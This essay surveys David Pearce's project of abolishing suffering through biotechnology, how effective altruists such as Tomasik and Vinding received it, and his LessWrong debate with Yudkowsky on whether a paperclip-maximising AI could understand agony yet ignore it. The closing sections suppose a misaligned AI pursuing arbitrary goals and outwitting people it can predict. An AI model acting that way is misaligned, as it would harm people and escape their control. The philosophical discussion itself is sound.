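# David Pearce, effective altruism and the rationalist community

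## Pearce's ethics and his place in effective altruism

David Pearce (born 1959) is a British philosopher who argues that biotechnology can and should end suffering in all sentient life. He won a scholarship to Oxford to read politics, philosophy and economics but never finished a degree, and he has worked outside academia. His best-known work is *The Hedonistic Imperative*, a manifesto he self-published online in 1995. He wrote it in about six weeks, he recalls in *What Is It Like To Be A Philosopher?* (2022), an interview with the philosopher Clifford Sosis. Nick Bostrom, then a postgraduate, was an early reader and later helped found research on existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival or long-term potential. In 1998 Pearce and Bostrom founded the World Transhumanist Association, now Humanity+, to promote the use of technology to overcome human biological limits.

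Many of Pearce's readers and critics belong to two communities that formed after the book appeared. Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find which ways of helping others do the most good. Its members have put money and careers into global health, farm animal welfare and the risks of advanced AI. The rationalist community is the circle of writers and readers around LessWrong, a forum that Eliezer Yudkowsky founded. He also co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the danger from superintelligent AI. The two communities share many members.

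### A goal, a method and a moral theory

Discussions of Pearce often conflate his goal, his method and his moral theory. The goal of his abolitionist project is a world in which no sentient creature has an experience below hedonic zero, the neutral point between unpleasant and pleasant. He expects genetic changes to achieve most of this. Parents would select or edit embryos for high pain tolerance and a happy default mood. Cultured meat would replace most animal farming, and humanity would then outlaw the rest. For wild animals, Pearce relies on gene drives, engineered stretches of DNA that can spread through a wild population even when they make survival less likely. He argues that with gene drives and contraception, people could keep animal numbers steady without starvation and turn predators into plant-eaters. In 1995 he knew of no such tool, so he relied on self-replicating nanorobots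 to reach the oceans.

Pearce thinks all this will take centuries. *The Hedonistic Imperative* (Pearce and Joy, 2025), an anniversary interview named after his book, discusses the obstacles. Ordinary reproduction will keep passing on the old genes unless nearly all parents accept editing, factory farming is cheap and still spreading, and embryo editing stalled after the scandal over He Jiankui, the Chinese scientist who created the first gene-edited babies. Embryo research has since advanced, and Pearce's website, HedWeb (2026), notes a June 2026 *Nature News* report on the first precise genome editing of human embryos, though the technique is far from ready for the clinic.

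Pearce's method is hedonic recalibration. People tend to return to a personal set-point of mood after both good and bad events, a tendency psychologists call the hedonic treadmill. Pearce would leave this tendency in place but raise the set-point.

He explains the idea with a schematic scale, which he repeated to German television viewers in replies collected in HedWeb's *Social Media Unsorted Postings* (2025). Human experience today runs from -10 to +10. In a reformed future it might run from +70 to +100. Someone who touched a hot stove might then drop from +95 to +72. The drop would serve as a warning, as pain does now, yet the low point would still feel better than the best moments of a present-day life. Pearce calls such states gradients of bliss. He answers the complaint that life without suffering would be emotionally flat by pointing out that the future range is wider than today's,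 30 points against 20, and so leaves more room for contrast.

The gradients distinguish Pearce's proposal from "wireheading", the constant electrical stimulation of the brain's reward centres. Pearce was enthusiastic about wireheading as a teenager. He gave it up as a blueprint because uniform pleasure carries no information, so a creature that always felt it could not use its feelings to avoid danger.

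The numbers are illustrative. As evidence, Pearce cites a few people with unusually high set-points, including Jo Cameron, whose mutations leave her with almost no pain or anxiety. Such cases show that a person can function with very little suffering, but not that +70 is biologically reachable or that a whole society of such people would work. Pearce wants researchers to look for the less obvious pitfalls.

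He also claims that recalibration would not change people's values. In the Future of Life Institute podcast *The Metaethics of Joy, Suffering, and Artificial Intelligence* (2018), he asks listeners to imagine 100 people who support 100 different football teams. Their wishes conflict, so no policy can satisfy them all, but raising everyone's set-point would improve all 100 lives without anyone having to change teams. Pearce thinks his utopia, unlike older ones, does not ask people to accept somebody else's idea of the good life.

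Brian Tomasik, the other guest on the podcast and a writer on reducing suffering whom Pearce's book influenced, agreed only in part. He said happier people might quarrel less, but some appetites have no limit, and those who want as much power as possible will tend to get it. Pearce also concedes to readers of Pearce and Joy that the promise that values will survive intact is the "homely story" he tells conservative audiences, and that he expects the change to transform life beyond what we can now imagine. This leaves the modest claim that a better mood does not in itself require anyone to give up a belief or a friendship, though values would probably shift over generations.

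Pearce is a negative utilitarian, which means he thinks the overriding moral aim is to minimise suffering. In his version, happiness matters only in choosing between outcomes that contain equal suffering. He illustrates this view with Ursula Le Guin's story about Omelas, a city whose delights depend on the torment of a single child. Pearce would walk away from Omelas however large and happy it was.

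Negative utilitarianism is a sufficient reason to want suffering gone, but one can accept the project without it, as Pearce and Davis say explicitly in *High-Tech Jainism* (2023). A doctor, a Buddhist or a Christian already has a reason to support the project if they think that involuntary suffering is bad and that people should prevent it where they can do so without losing anything more important. Pearce cites the World Health Organization's definition of health as complete physical, mental and social well-being, and compares pain-free life with pain-free surgery, which nobody now needs a moral theory to defend. But a negative utilitarian and a doctor may still disagree about how much a society should spend or risk to remove the last traces of suffering, because that depends on how heavily suffering weighs against everything else.

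Pearce denies that his ethic is joyless. He reasons that a negative utilitarian wants to remove boredom, disappointment and even the faintest regret that life is not better, so the theory favours superhuman bliss if other things are equal. But a world where wellbeing ranged from +1 to +5 would also contain no suffering. Unless its inhabitants felt their modest pleasures as a lack, the duty to minimise suffering would give no reason to aim higher. The only reason would be a tiebreaker that favours more bliss when suffering is equal.

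### Would a negative utilitarian destroy the world?

Philosophers have long objected to negative utilitarianism with the benevolent world-destroyer argument. If the overriding duty is to minimise suffering, it seems to follow that anyone able to end all life quickly ought to do so, because any future with sentient creatures will contain some suffering, or at least a risk of it, and a lifeless world will contain none. Killing everything would also be easier than rewriting the genomes of the biosphere. The means of destruction varies between versions of the argument, and examples include a doomsday bomb, a runaway AI and a vacuum phase transition, a hypothetical change in the basic state of space that would spread outwards and destroy whatever it reached.

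Lucas Perry, who hosted the 2018 podcast, avoids the conclusion by rejecting the first premise. He counts future happiness as a good and thinks there is a duty to create more happy beings. Pearce's theory commits him to that premise, so he responds to the conclusion with practical arguments.

Pearce says the world "does not have an off switch". This seems to conflict with his remark in the same conversation that sterilising the planet is now technically feasible, but the two are compatible if he means that nobody has a reliable and painless way to do it. He adds that negative utilitarians will achieve more by working with religious and secular people who love life than by dwelling on apocalyptic scenarios. He also thinks that giving up having children would not work, because people who want children would supply the next generation and pass on their own dispositions.

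In Pearce and Davis he goes further and proposes that the law should treat all sentient life, human and nonhuman, as sacred. He does not believe that life is sacred, but he thinks the history of the twentieth century shows that people are too fallible to judge which lives to end, so a firm rule against killing will lead to less suffering. Philosophers call this indirect utilitarianism, because the agent follows a rule instead of calculating each case. Pearce regards it as plain negative utilitarianism applied with some realism about people.

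Tomasik reaches the same conclusion in the podcast for strategic reasons. He argues that an attempt to destroy the world would almost certainly fail and would leave the public appalled by the cause of reducing suffering. He compares this to the harm that violent animal rights activists have plausibly done to their movement's reputation. Such an attempt would therefore most likely increase suffering by harming those who work to reduce it.

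These are good reasons for an actual negative utilitarian not to attempt anything of the kind, but they all depend on facts that the thought experiment can change. If a button were certain to work, instantly and painlessly, no failed plot would discredit the movement and no public would remain to turn against it. The rule against killing would also lose its rationale, which was to guard against error. In theory, then, negative utilitarianism still implies that one should press the button.

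Pearce accepts this implication. He told Sosis and his own readers that he would press a notional OFF button, and that Bostrom is appalled by this side of his ethics. He also holds that people who will not accept all the implications of a theory should find a better one. His critics agree with him that the theory implies pressing the button, but they regard this as a refutation, while he regards it as a correct if unwelcome result.

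Pearce makes a countercharge against classical utilitarianism, the view that one should maximise happiness minus suffering and count both equally. He argues that a superintelligence with that goal would have reason to convert everything within reach into utilitronium, his term for matter and energy arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible. He calls the expanding front of this conversion the utilitronium shockwave. It would destroy people, and even a civilisation that had abolished suffering and lived between +70 and +100, because the same matter would yield more happiness as utilitronium. Pearce concludes that his own theory poses less of an existential risk than classical utilitarianism.

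The comparison favours Pearce when applied to a future free of suffering. A negative utilitarian would not object to such a civilisation, provided that suffering could not return, and Pearce proposes several layers of genetic safeguards to prevent that. The comparison goes against him in the present world, because negative utilitarianism already gives a reason to end it, while classical utilitarianism gives a reason to launch a shockwave only to someone with the technology to do so. In any case, a flaw in classical utilitarianism would not remove the flaw in his own theory. Pearce also does not find the shockwave repugnant in itself. He said in 2022 that he would not hesitate to set one off if he got the chance, which is consistent with his premises because a shockwave would also end suffering.

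### Talks, advisory roles and influence on institutions

Pearce spoke on abolitionist bioethics at EA Global: Melbourne in 2015, part of the movement's own conference series. In 2025 he spoke at two conferences on AI, animals and possible machine minds. AI for Animals, now called Sentient Futures, organised both and scheduled them close to EA Global conferences. The audiences surely overlapped, but the group presented the events as meetings of its own emerging field rather than as EA events.

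The first took place at the University of California, Berkeley, on 1 and 2 March 2025 and drew nearly 550 participants in person and online. Pearce's talk, "Blueprint for a Pan-Species Welfare State", applied the abolitionist project to wild animals. He argued that evolution produces immense suffering, but that humans can now edit their own genes and will soon be able to program the rest of the biosphere. Fertility control would replace famine and predation in limiting animal populations, and AI would monitor every cubic metre of the planet. In HedWeb's collection, Pearce wrote that he was surprised to find a serious audience, and that a decade earlier wild animal suffering had been a subject for cranks.

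The London conference, AI, Animals, & Digital Minds, met at University College London on 30 May 2025, with about 115 people attending in person. In his talk, "Darwinian Hellworlds and Cosmic Rescue Missions", Pearce considered who could help if other planets have ecosystems as full of pain as Earth's, a question he had largely left aside in Berkeley. He argued that biological astronauts almost certainly could not cross the distances, so the task would fall to AI sent from Earth. Pearce leans towards the view that life is extremely rare, but he set that aside for the sake of the argument. He also argued that digital computers are unlikely to become sentient in the near term, which put him at odds with many participants.

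Sentient Futures reported that the talk had "significantly changed thinking" for multiple attendees. The feedback form does not show which way their thinking changed or whether anyone acted on it. Across the London events, only about 15% of respondents reported a major change in their thinking, so Pearce's talk stood out.

The EA Forum, effective altruism's main discussion site, has a reference entry on Pearce that lists him on the advisory boards of the Qualia Research Institute, the Organisation for the Prevention of Intense Suffering, the Center on Long-Term Risk and the Lifeboat Foundation, a nonprofit concerned with existential risks. The biography of Pearce on the Lifeboat Foundation's *Advisory Board* page lists his posts at the other organisations in nearly the same words, so the two listings may not be independent, and the roles need some checking.

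The Center on Long-Term Risk studies how to prevent s-risks, risks of suffering on an astronomical scale. An older version of its *Team* page, from about 2023, listed Pearce among advisers who reviewed and contributed to its work without pay. By November 2026 the center no longer listed him, though it still listed Tomasik. Its staff study conflict and cooperation between AI systems and how language models go wrong, and none of them works on genome reform.

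The Qualia Research Institute, which tries to describe subjective experience mathematically, confirmed his appointment itself. Dion announced it in *Welcoming QRI's Board of Advisors* (2021), alongside those of Scott Alexander, one of the best-known rationalist bloggers, and Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI. The institute's *The Team* page now lists Zaremba among past and occasional contributors, and it is unclear whether Pearce still advises the institute. Of the four bodies, it is the closest to his aims. In *Building a New Science of Consciousness*, the institute describes its collaborators as committed to suffering-focused ethics and to technologies that improve well-being, but it works mainly on a theory of experience, not on editing genomes. For the Organisation for the Prevention of Intense Suffering, the evidence is the two outside listings.

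The public record of Pearce's talks and posts shows no sign that effective altruism has adopted the abolitionist project, such as a grant for research on hedonic set-points or an EA organisation with the project as its mission, and Pearce does not claim any. An invitation to speak shows that organisers found him worth hearing, and an unpaid advisory post shows goodwill on both sides. In 2022 he said that the project needed fame, wealth and action more than further philosophical talk from him, and in 2023 he called his movement "still fairly fringe".

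Pearce's appearances in 2026 include debates at the Institute of Art and Ideas, a British organisation that stages public philosophy events, and a podcast on whether to abolish suffering. In his HedWeb posts that year, he writes that talk of "ending suffering" alarms many people who work on existential risk, because they fear an AI that would end it by ending life. He gives this as one reason he talks so much about paradise. The EA Forum's reading list on Pearce includes Tomasik's essay "Why I don't focus on the Hedonistic Imperative".

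## What suffering-focused altruists took from Pearce and what they rejected

Pearce has changed some altruists' values but has had much less success in changing what they work on. Brian Tomasik and Magnus Vinding are among the best-known writers in suffering-focused ethics, the family of moral views that prioritize reducing suffering. Both credit Pearce with helping to lead them to such a view, but both have written essays on why they do not prioritize the abolitionist project.

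### What they owe to Pearce

Tomasik recalls in *History of this website* that he was 19 when he read *The Hedonistic Imperative* and wrote to Pearce with questions. Until then he had been a conventional utilitarian who considered creating new happy beings a moral priority. Pearce wrote back asking how he could encourage Tomasik to get a website, and soon reserved a domain name for him. That year, 2006, Tomasik came to think that happiness could not compare with the awfulness of experiences such as torture. In 2008 he renamed the site *Essays on Reducing Suffering*.

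Pearce was one of several influences on Tomasik. Tomasik also mentions a friend who believed that happiness could not outweigh extreme suffering, and he told the Future of Life Institute podcast that his view ultimately rests on emotion, including his memory of intense suffering. According to the encyclopedia article *Brian Tomasik*, he had a chronic and very painful inflammation of the oesophagus as a teenager. The article also lists Peter Singer, Bernard Rollin, Yew-Kwang Ng and Pearce as influences on his concern for wild animals. According to the EA Forum's *Brian Tomasik*, he co-founded the Foundational Research Institute in 2013, and it became the Center on Long-Term Risk in 2020. Singer has since credited Tomasik and two others with making wild animal suffering a serious topic in animal ethics, so Pearce has probably influenced some people who never read his work.

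Vinding was a classical utilitarian who rejected suffering-focused arguments out of hand. He admits in *Suffering-Focused Ethics* (2020) that he mostly avoided thinking about how bad suffering can get. Pearce's promise of a happy ending made the subject bearable. In *Priorities for reducing suffering*, Vinding writes that it "eased my optimistic mind into prioritizing suffering", and that without it he might still oppose suffering-focused views. He dedicated *Effective Altruism* (2018) to Pearce and later co-founded the Center for Reducing Suffering, a research organisation.

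### Why Tomasik works on other things

In *Why I Don't Focus on the Hedonistic Imperative*, Tomasik (2016) shares Pearce's concern with suffering but objects to addressing it through better drugs, genetic engineering, brain research and related technologies. His main reason is that he thinks machine intelligence will probably replace biological life within a few hundred years. He guesses that the chance of Earth losing most of its biological life in that time is above 50%. Pearce expects abolishing suffering to take centuries, by which time few animals might remain to benefit.

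Tomasik thinks that even if biology does survive, early work gains little. Either civilisation will have collapsed and nobody will have the resources to redesign the biosphere, or it will have advanced and people will be able to do so far more easily and cheaply than we could. But people in an advanced civilisation would still have to want to redesign it, and animals would go on suffering in the meantime. The argument is therefore stronger against early laboratory work than against early campaigning.

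Tomasik does favour campaigning, though for different ends. He thinks the values and power relations of the future matter more than any one technology, so he would rather influence the development of artificial general intelligence, steer political and social trends, or spread concern for suffering. He is interested in a beneficial technology mainly for its effect on who will hold power later.

He also doubts that abolition would last. Evolution produced creatures that feel both happiness and suffering rather than creatures motivated by gradients of bliss, so suffering may give some competitive advantage. People who kept the capacity to suffer might then outcompete those who gave it up, unless a single world authority stopped the competition.

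Pearce concedes part of this in his 2016 postings on HedWeb. He reasons that if a creature's mood set-point made little difference to its behaviour, evolution would have produced contented species about as often as discontented ones, but it did not. A permanently good mood biases behaviour in risky ways. He still expects suffering to disappear, because parents will soon be able to choose their children's set-points and he doubts that many will choose low ones. That is a good answer to Tomasik's worry if parents choose for their children's happiness, but not if they choose for success in a competitive world.

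Tomasik also worries that the research could do harm. Neuroscience may speed up the arrival of powerful AI and help people create digital beings that suffer. Biotechnology may make catastrophes more likely, and if genetically enhanced children were more intelligent, they would speed up the development of dangerous technologies along with useful ones. Tomasik says only that the net effect is unclear and may be negative, which is a reason for caution but not much of a reason to prefer any particular alternative.

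He adds that human well-being is hardly neglected, because people in rich countries already pay for better moods, and drug companies would surely have found large improvements if they were easy to find. This argument applies more clearly to treating depression, where companies have an obvious market, than to Pearce's proposal to raise the set-point of people who are well. Tomasik grants that technological approaches have received less attention than the general pursuit of happiness.

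### The expected-value argument about digital minds

Pearce does not believe digital computers will ever be conscious, so he might dismiss concerns about machine suffering. Tomasik replies that even a sceptic should give digital consciousness some probability, and that the future may contain far more digital minds than biological ones. The possibility could therefore dominate a calculation of expected value, which multiplies the size of each outcome by its probability. Vinding illustrates the method with two bets. A 50% chance of winning $10,000 has an expected value of $5,000, while a 1% chance of winning $1 million has an expected value of $10,000, so the second bet is better.

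To apply this to digital minds, suppose, with invented numbers, that future biological suffering will total 1 unit and that digital suffering will total 1,000 units if digital minds can feel. Someone who thinks there is only a 1% chance that they can should still expect 10 units of digital suffering, ten times the biological total.

The size of a problem does not settle where to work, however, because some problems are harder to influence. Suppose further that a career spent on genome reform would prevent 1% of biological suffering, and that a career spent on the values of machines would prevent 0.1% of any digital suffering. The comparison then looks like this:

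| Probability that digital minds can feel | Expected digital suffering (units) | Prevented by work on machines (units) | Prevented by genome reform (units) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| 1% | 10 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.1% | 1 | 0.001 | 0.01 |

With these figures, work on machines does better if the probability is above 1%, and genome reform does better if it is below. Different assumptions could move that threshold far up or down, and nobody has measured any of the quantities. Tomasik claims only that digital scenarios "might still dominate". The argument supports that claim, so doubting digital consciousness is not enough to justify ignoring it.

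Pearce's direct reply to the essay, a short 2016 post, does not dispute the arithmetic. He asks how someone who wants to minimise suffering should respond if computers can feel and biological creatures will soon be a minority. He also says he would think it much more likely that computers can feel if experiments refuted his theory of how the brain unifies experience. This implies that he does not put the probability at zero, and it makes his disagreement with Tomasik largely about the facts of consciousness.

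Pearce raises a more general objection in *David Pearce on Longtermism*, his answer to a question about the view that the most important effects of our actions are those on the very long-run future. He writes that if the inquisitor Tomás de Torquemada had been right about Hell, torturing people to save them from eternal torment might have been defensible, but he was wrong and the suffering was for nothing. Pearce admits that pressing the comparison would be unfair, since effective altruists do not propose to torment anyone. But it does show a weakness in expected-value reasoning, because a large enough imagined stake can outweigh any present evil, however improbable the stake is. Tomasik's argument is therefore safest when digital feeling has a substantial probability, and weakest when it multiplies a tiny probability by an enormous number of minds.

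Even if biological creatures will always account for most suffering, Tomasik would still prioritize the values and power relations that determine how they are treated.

### Fewer wild animals or happier ones

Tomasik also works on wild animal suffering in the nearer term, partly because he finds it emotionally satisfying. He agrees with Pearce about the scale of the problem but is much more pessimistic about human compassion. He points out that in 2016 campaigners could not even persuade governments to outlaw factory farming, and people were still debating whether to use gene drives against mosquitoes, which by his count would save more than a million human lives a year. He finds it almost unimaginable that people would use the same risky technology across nature for the sake of insects.

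He therefore prefers to reduce the number of wild animals, especially invertebrates, by encouraging things people already do for their own reasons. In Tomasik and Nam's *Interview about Ethics and Effective Altruism* (2016), he gives the example of replacing grass lawns with gravel, which supports far fewer small creatures. His essay also recommends spending less on habitat conservation and rewilding. It mentions palm-oil production that destroys rainforest, though he is unsure of its net effect on insects. He guesses that humans may already have cut the total suffering on Earth by about 10% by shrinking wild populations, and puts a question mark after the figure.

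The guess depends on how many invertebrates human land use has removed and how much, if anything, each one felt. The proposal also depends on one's ethics. Someone who only wants to minimise suffering would prefer fewer animals as long as the animals suffer at all. Someone who also values happy animal lives would prefer this only if they believed that most wild lives contain more bad than good.

The philosopher Kyle Johannsen, one of the critics covered in the article *Brian Tomasik*, argues that the duty not to kill or displace animals is stricter than the duty to relieve their suffering, so deliberately destroying habitats would be wrong even if it reduced suffering. Tyler John and Jeff Sebo warn that this way of thinking could weaken people's empathy for wild animals. Their objection is awkward for Tomasik because he considers it so important to spread concern for suffering.

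Pearce is more hopeful about public opinion. In his HedWeb postings he argued that most people would want to help a particular elephant in distress, and that they would respond better to "compassionate stewardship" than to "interfering with Nature". He also argued that gene drives would make helping so cheap that even weak benevolence could achieve a great deal. But he thought gene drives were too powerful to use yet, and he expected attitudes to change only after cultured meat had removed people's self-interest in animal farming. He was not sure whether the public would eventually find it more acceptable to dismantle ecosystems or to reform them.

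### Why Vinding disagrees despite sharing Pearce's ethics

Different views on machines might seem to explain Tomasik's disagreement with Pearce. They do not explain Vinding's, because he shares Pearce's doubts about digital sentience, which he defended in *Conversation with David Pearce about digital sentience and the binding problem* (2021). Vinding also agrees that minimising suffering is the overriding moral aim, and that humanity should ideally abolish suffering with biotechnology if that is the best way to minimise it. He disagrees with Pearce about how the most dedicated people, perhaps a thousand of them, should use their limited time and money.

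One of his four reasons is that suffering may make people kinder, a possibility that Tomasik also raises. Vinding cites Greenberg and colleagues, who found in 2018 that adults who reported childhood trauma had more empathy than other adults, and that empathy rose with the severity of the trauma. Xiao and colleagues found in 2015 that physical pain made people more sympathetic in their moral judgements. Humans are the only creatures who can reduce suffering systematically, so Vinding thinks it could be dangerous to make them unable to feel it. If people are going to edit human genes, he would rather they did so to increase compassion.

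The trauma finding is a correlation, so it does not show whether the suffering caused the empathy. Vinding also acknowledges that Jo Cameron, who feels almost no pain or anxiety, is reportedly exceptionally kind. He concludes only that abolishing human suffering should not be a leading priority now.

Vinding argues that the main obstacle to abolition is a lack of will. Pearce largely agrees, and wrote in 2016 that almost all his doubts about a happy future for the biosphere were social and political. If they are right, Vinding says, reformers should try directly to make people more willing to reduce suffering. That would help the abolitionist project, and would still be useful if the project turned out to be a mistake.

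Vinding gives most weight to how future suffering is distributed. A government that wants to maximise revenue should concentrate on the richest, because they have most of the money. Someone who wants to minimise suffering should likewise concentrate on the worst possible futures, because those contain most of the suffering. A future in which humanity completes the abolitionist project is almost by definition not one of them. Bringing abolition forward by a century would therefore prevent much less suffering, in expectation, than significantly reducing the probability or severity of s-risks.

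The analogy leaves out probability, since the rich certainly exist but the worst futures may never happen. Vinding argues in his book that the probability is not negligible and that the scale makes up for the uncertainty, because space colonisation could produce more than ten million times as much suffering as the Earth could ever contain. This does not require conscious computers. He cites Bostrom's estimate that the accessible universe could support at least 10^34 years of biological human life.

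Pearce, however, doubts that sentient biological beings can travel between solar systems. If he is right about both computers and space travel, astronomical suffering could not arise in the most obvious ways, and suffering on Earth becomes relatively more important. Yet Vinding reports that he and Pearce have agreed in conversation that avoiding worst-case outcomes is plausibly the main priority. Pearce therefore needs to show that promoting abolition is among the best ways to avoid such outcomes.

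Vinding's last reason is about the word "abolition". People tend to care more about helping 10 individuals out of 10 than 10 out of 100, even though the benefit is the same, so the prospect of ending all suffering on Earth may distract them from preventing more suffering elsewhere. The word also invites the objection that removing all suffering would be risky, which hardly applies to reducing the most intense suffering. But Vinding knows from his own experience that an inspiring goal can attract people who would be put off by talk of misery. He wants to keep abolition as one message among several, and still thinks advocating it is much better than most things people could do.

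### Smallpox and technical blueprints

Vinding considers a defence of Pearce based on smallpox. Eradicating smallpox on Earth was surely the best way to ensure that it never spread through space, so perhaps the same is true of suffering. He replies that smallpox was a much simpler problem, because it was an infectious disease with no useful function in its victims. Suffering evolved to serve a function, and removing it could have unintended effects on the mind.

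He adds that even someone worried about smallpox in space might have achieved more by preventing the spread of life forms vulnerable to the disease than by working on eradication. Governments and large organisations were already working on eradication, so a few extra people would have made little difference. This reply is less convincing than the point about function. Governments funded the eradication of smallpox, but none has adopted the abolition of suffering as a goal, so extra effort might make more difference in Pearce's project than in the smallpox campaign.

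Another defence is that people ignore suffering because they think nothing can be done about it. On this view, detailed technical plans would create the will to act. Pearce has said that a serious ethical debate about the future of sentience must wait until people know what is feasible. Vinding replies that ending factory farming is technically straightforward, yet most people go on paying for it. He suspects that they give little thought to the suffering of others, especially animals. He expects vivid examples and reasoned arguments to move them more than technical plans would, though he treats this as an empirical question.

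Factory farming does show that a feasible solution is not enough. It is less clear that the example favours moral argument, since decades of argument have not ended the practice either. Pearce's hope that cultured meat will change people's minds suggests a third possibility, that a cheap substitute might end factory farming when neither a plan nor an argument could.

### Pearce's case for genome reform as a long-term policy

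In his answer on longtermism, Pearce denies that his project is short-sighted. Genes can long outlive the organisms that carry them, so editing the genes that future generations inherit is a policy for the distant future. He also thinks this work has to come early, because humanity will not redesign ecosystems out of compassion while it still runs slaughterhouses, and a modest civilisation with a hedonic range of +10 to +20 would have to come before one with a range of +90 to +100. He fears that longtermists will neglect creatures suffering now for the sake of a galactic civilisation that never arrives.

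The claim about genes assumes that later generations will keep the edits, and Tomasik's argument about competition challenges that assumption. The warning about distraction applies more strongly to people who want to fill the universe with happy beings than to Tomasik and Vinding, who want to prevent suffering on a larger scale.

Pearce also argues that ending suffering would make human extinction less likely, because people who love life want to preserve it, while uncontrollable suffering is associated with nihilism. He adds that many powerful people who are not depressed are also disposed to bring the world down with them if they fail, citing Hitler's order in March 1945 to wreck Germany's infrastructure. If he is right, even people who care mainly about survival should support genome reform. Pearce admits that he distrusts his own judgement here because the conclusion suits him so well.

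The argument also does not answer Vinding's question. A civilisation can avoid extinction and still spread suffering across space, and some of the worst outcomes Vinding has in mind can happen only if civilisation survives. Pearce would need to show that people who had never suffered would be less likely to inflict suffering on others or tolerate it, and the studies of empathy that Vinding cites give some reason to fear the opposite.

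## Whether a mind that understood pain would have to care about it

Eliezer Yudkowsky once agreed with Pearce. "I used to be a Pearcean, ya know, hence the Superhappies," he wrote in the comments under LessWrong's *Decision Theory FAQ* (last updated March 2013). At 16 he had read some of Pearce's work and accepted a duty to become as intelligent as possible, so that he could be as happy as possible as soon as possible. In 2003 he concluded that no fact about happiness could compel every mind to pursue it. Once he no longer felt the duty, he decided that he did not really want to be extremely happy all the time.

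The Superhappies are aliens in his story *Three Worlds Collide* (2009). They have removed suffering from their own lives and are horrified that humans let children feel pain. They propose to change humans so that they no longer suffer, as part of a compromise with another alien species that eats its young. In one ending the humans give in, and in the other they blow up a star to cut the Superhappies off, killing an enormous number of people.

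Yudkowsky said that the conflict in the story was about whether people should want to be extremely happy and had nothing to do with metaethics, the study of what moral claims are and what could make them true. Two people who agree about metaethics could still answer the Superhappies differently. Yudkowsky granted that the change might leave most of him intact but saw no reason to make it if he did not want it. He and Pearce both hope for a future of very intelligent beings who are happy most of the time. They also agree that one can support raising people's hedonic set-points without sharing Pearce's philosophy.

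Their main dispute under the FAQ was whether some facts would motivate any mind that knew them. Yudkowsky thought this mattered in practice because it bears on whether an AI built without special care would make everyone happy or turn them into paperclips.

### From hamburgers to paperclips

The dispute began with Jane, a character in the FAQ who chooses a hamburger. Pearce objected that Jane was irrational because she discounted the cow's much stronger preference not to be harmed. A hamburger, he said, gives hardly more pleasure than a veggieburger, while having one's throat slit is exceptionally unpleasant. He argued that a scientifically literate Jane would adopt the philosopher Thomas Nagel's "view from nowhere", recognise that the cow's experiences are as real as her own, and act on the stronger preference. Pearce compared a human-centred bias in decision theory to an Earth-centred bias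 in physics.

Yudkowsky replied with the paperclip maximiser, an imagined AI that chooses whatever action leads to the most paperclips. It illustrates the orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. Pearce doubted that such an AI could truly understand suffering and remain indifferent to it. His argument, put together from several comments, has four premises:

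1. Agony is bad for its subject by its very nature.
2. No subject is privileged, so agony matters equally whoever feels it.
3. Full knowledge of agony includes knowing what it is like.
4. Anyone who knows what it is like is moved to prevent it.

It would follow that a fully informed mind would not pursue paperclips at the cost of agony.

### Is agony bad by its nature?

The philosopher G. E. Moore argued that, whatever natural property a thing has, one can still sensibly ask whether the thing is good. Pearce thinks agony is an exception, because it is not an open question whether unbearable agony is bad for the person in it. He says experiences on the pleasure-pain axis, which runs from agony to bliss, have a built-in normative aspect "for reasons we simply don't understand".

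Yudkowsky thinks he does understand the reasons. On his account, the brain contains internal instructions to seek some states and avoid others. People can't see by introspection how these instructions work, so happiness feels desirable in itself. They then mistake a fact about their own motivation for a property of happiness. When they imagine another mind that fully understands happiness, they imagine it with the same instructions, so they expect it to want happiness too.

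Yudkowsky still thinks it is true that a happy universe is better than one full of paperclips, but he thinks "better" refers to a standard that other minds need not care about. He therefore calls himself a moral cognitivist, someone who thinks moral claims can be true or false, but not a moral realist. By "moral realism" he means the view that some facts compel every mind that knows them. Philosophers usually mean only that some moral claims are true independently of anyone's attitudes. One commenter pointed out that Yudkowsky might count as a realist on the simplest definitions.

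Yudkowsky only sketched how the brain might work, and he gave no experimental evidence in the thread. But Pearce claims to know something about all possible minds, so even the possibility that Yudkowsky is right is a problem for Pearce's claim. If nobody understands why agony seems bad in itself, nobody can rule out that the explanation lies in how animal brains are built.

Some effective altruists who reject moral realism make a different objection. "Pleasure is good" could mean that pleasure is unobjectionable and that people often come to want it, or that everyone should pursue as much of it as possible. Introspection may support the first claim, but it cannot support the second, because the second is about how to act in every part of life and not just about how pleasure feels.

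Robert Nozick's experience machine illustrates the gap. Many people would refuse to enter a machine that gave them a lifetime of ideal experiences, and they could refuse without being wrong about how those experiences would feel. In a variation, two lovers have searched for each other for a decade and given up hope. They are queueing separately for machines in which each will enjoy a reunion with a simulated partner. Someone who cared only about experience would have no reason to tell either of them that the real partner is a few kilometres away.

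These examples count more against hedonism about pleasure than against Pearce's claim about agony, since a person who would tell the lovers can still think that agony is bad for whoever feels it. But they also give a reason to doubt his other claim, that the pleasure-pain axis is the world's built-in measure of value and that nothing could matter without it.

### From one's own pain to everyone's

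Pearce argued that an ideally rational agent would weigh all preferences impartially. The *Decision Theory FAQ*, however, treats expected utility like the expected value of a bet, with each outcome measured by its value to the agent. Pearce would replace value to the agent with value to everyone, but the calculation doesn't require this. Yudkowsky pointed out that altruists can be rational too. Being rational in this sense means choosing the actions that best serve a given goal, whether that goal is to help everyone or to make paperclips.

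A commenter called pragmatist defended Pearce, arguing that if harming cows is bad, anyone who wants true beliefs should believe that it is, and anyone with that belief should not harm cows. Another commenter, Larks, replied that this shows only that we should believe moral facts if there are any, and that Pearce needed to show that there are some.

Jane could accept that the cow's agony is as real as her own and still order the hamburger. That might be callous, but it would not require a false belief about the cow. The paperclip maximiser is an even harder case for Pearce, because it is not selfish. It would let itself be destroyed if that led to more paperclips, so freeing it from egocentric bias would change nothing.

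### Can one understand a feeling without having it?

Yudkowsky thinks a paperclip maximiser could understand happiness completely without ever being happy. He takes knowing something to mean being able to narrow down the possible states of the universe. The AI could predict exactly how much Pearce would want happiness, and even why he would write about its ineffable appeal. Nothing a happy or suffering creature did would surprise it, so Yudkowsky thinks it would have nothing left to learn.

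Pearce replied that understanding involves more than prediction. To understand what it is like to be a bat, someone would have to know how echolocation feels. Another commenter added that an AI might learn which stimulus produces which response and still not know that pain hurts. Many people will find this persuasive, and Yudkowsky's definition of knowledge does not refute it. But he can show that a paperclip maximiser would be dangerous without refuting it, because an AI that could predict people perfectly could outwit them even if it had no idea how they felt.

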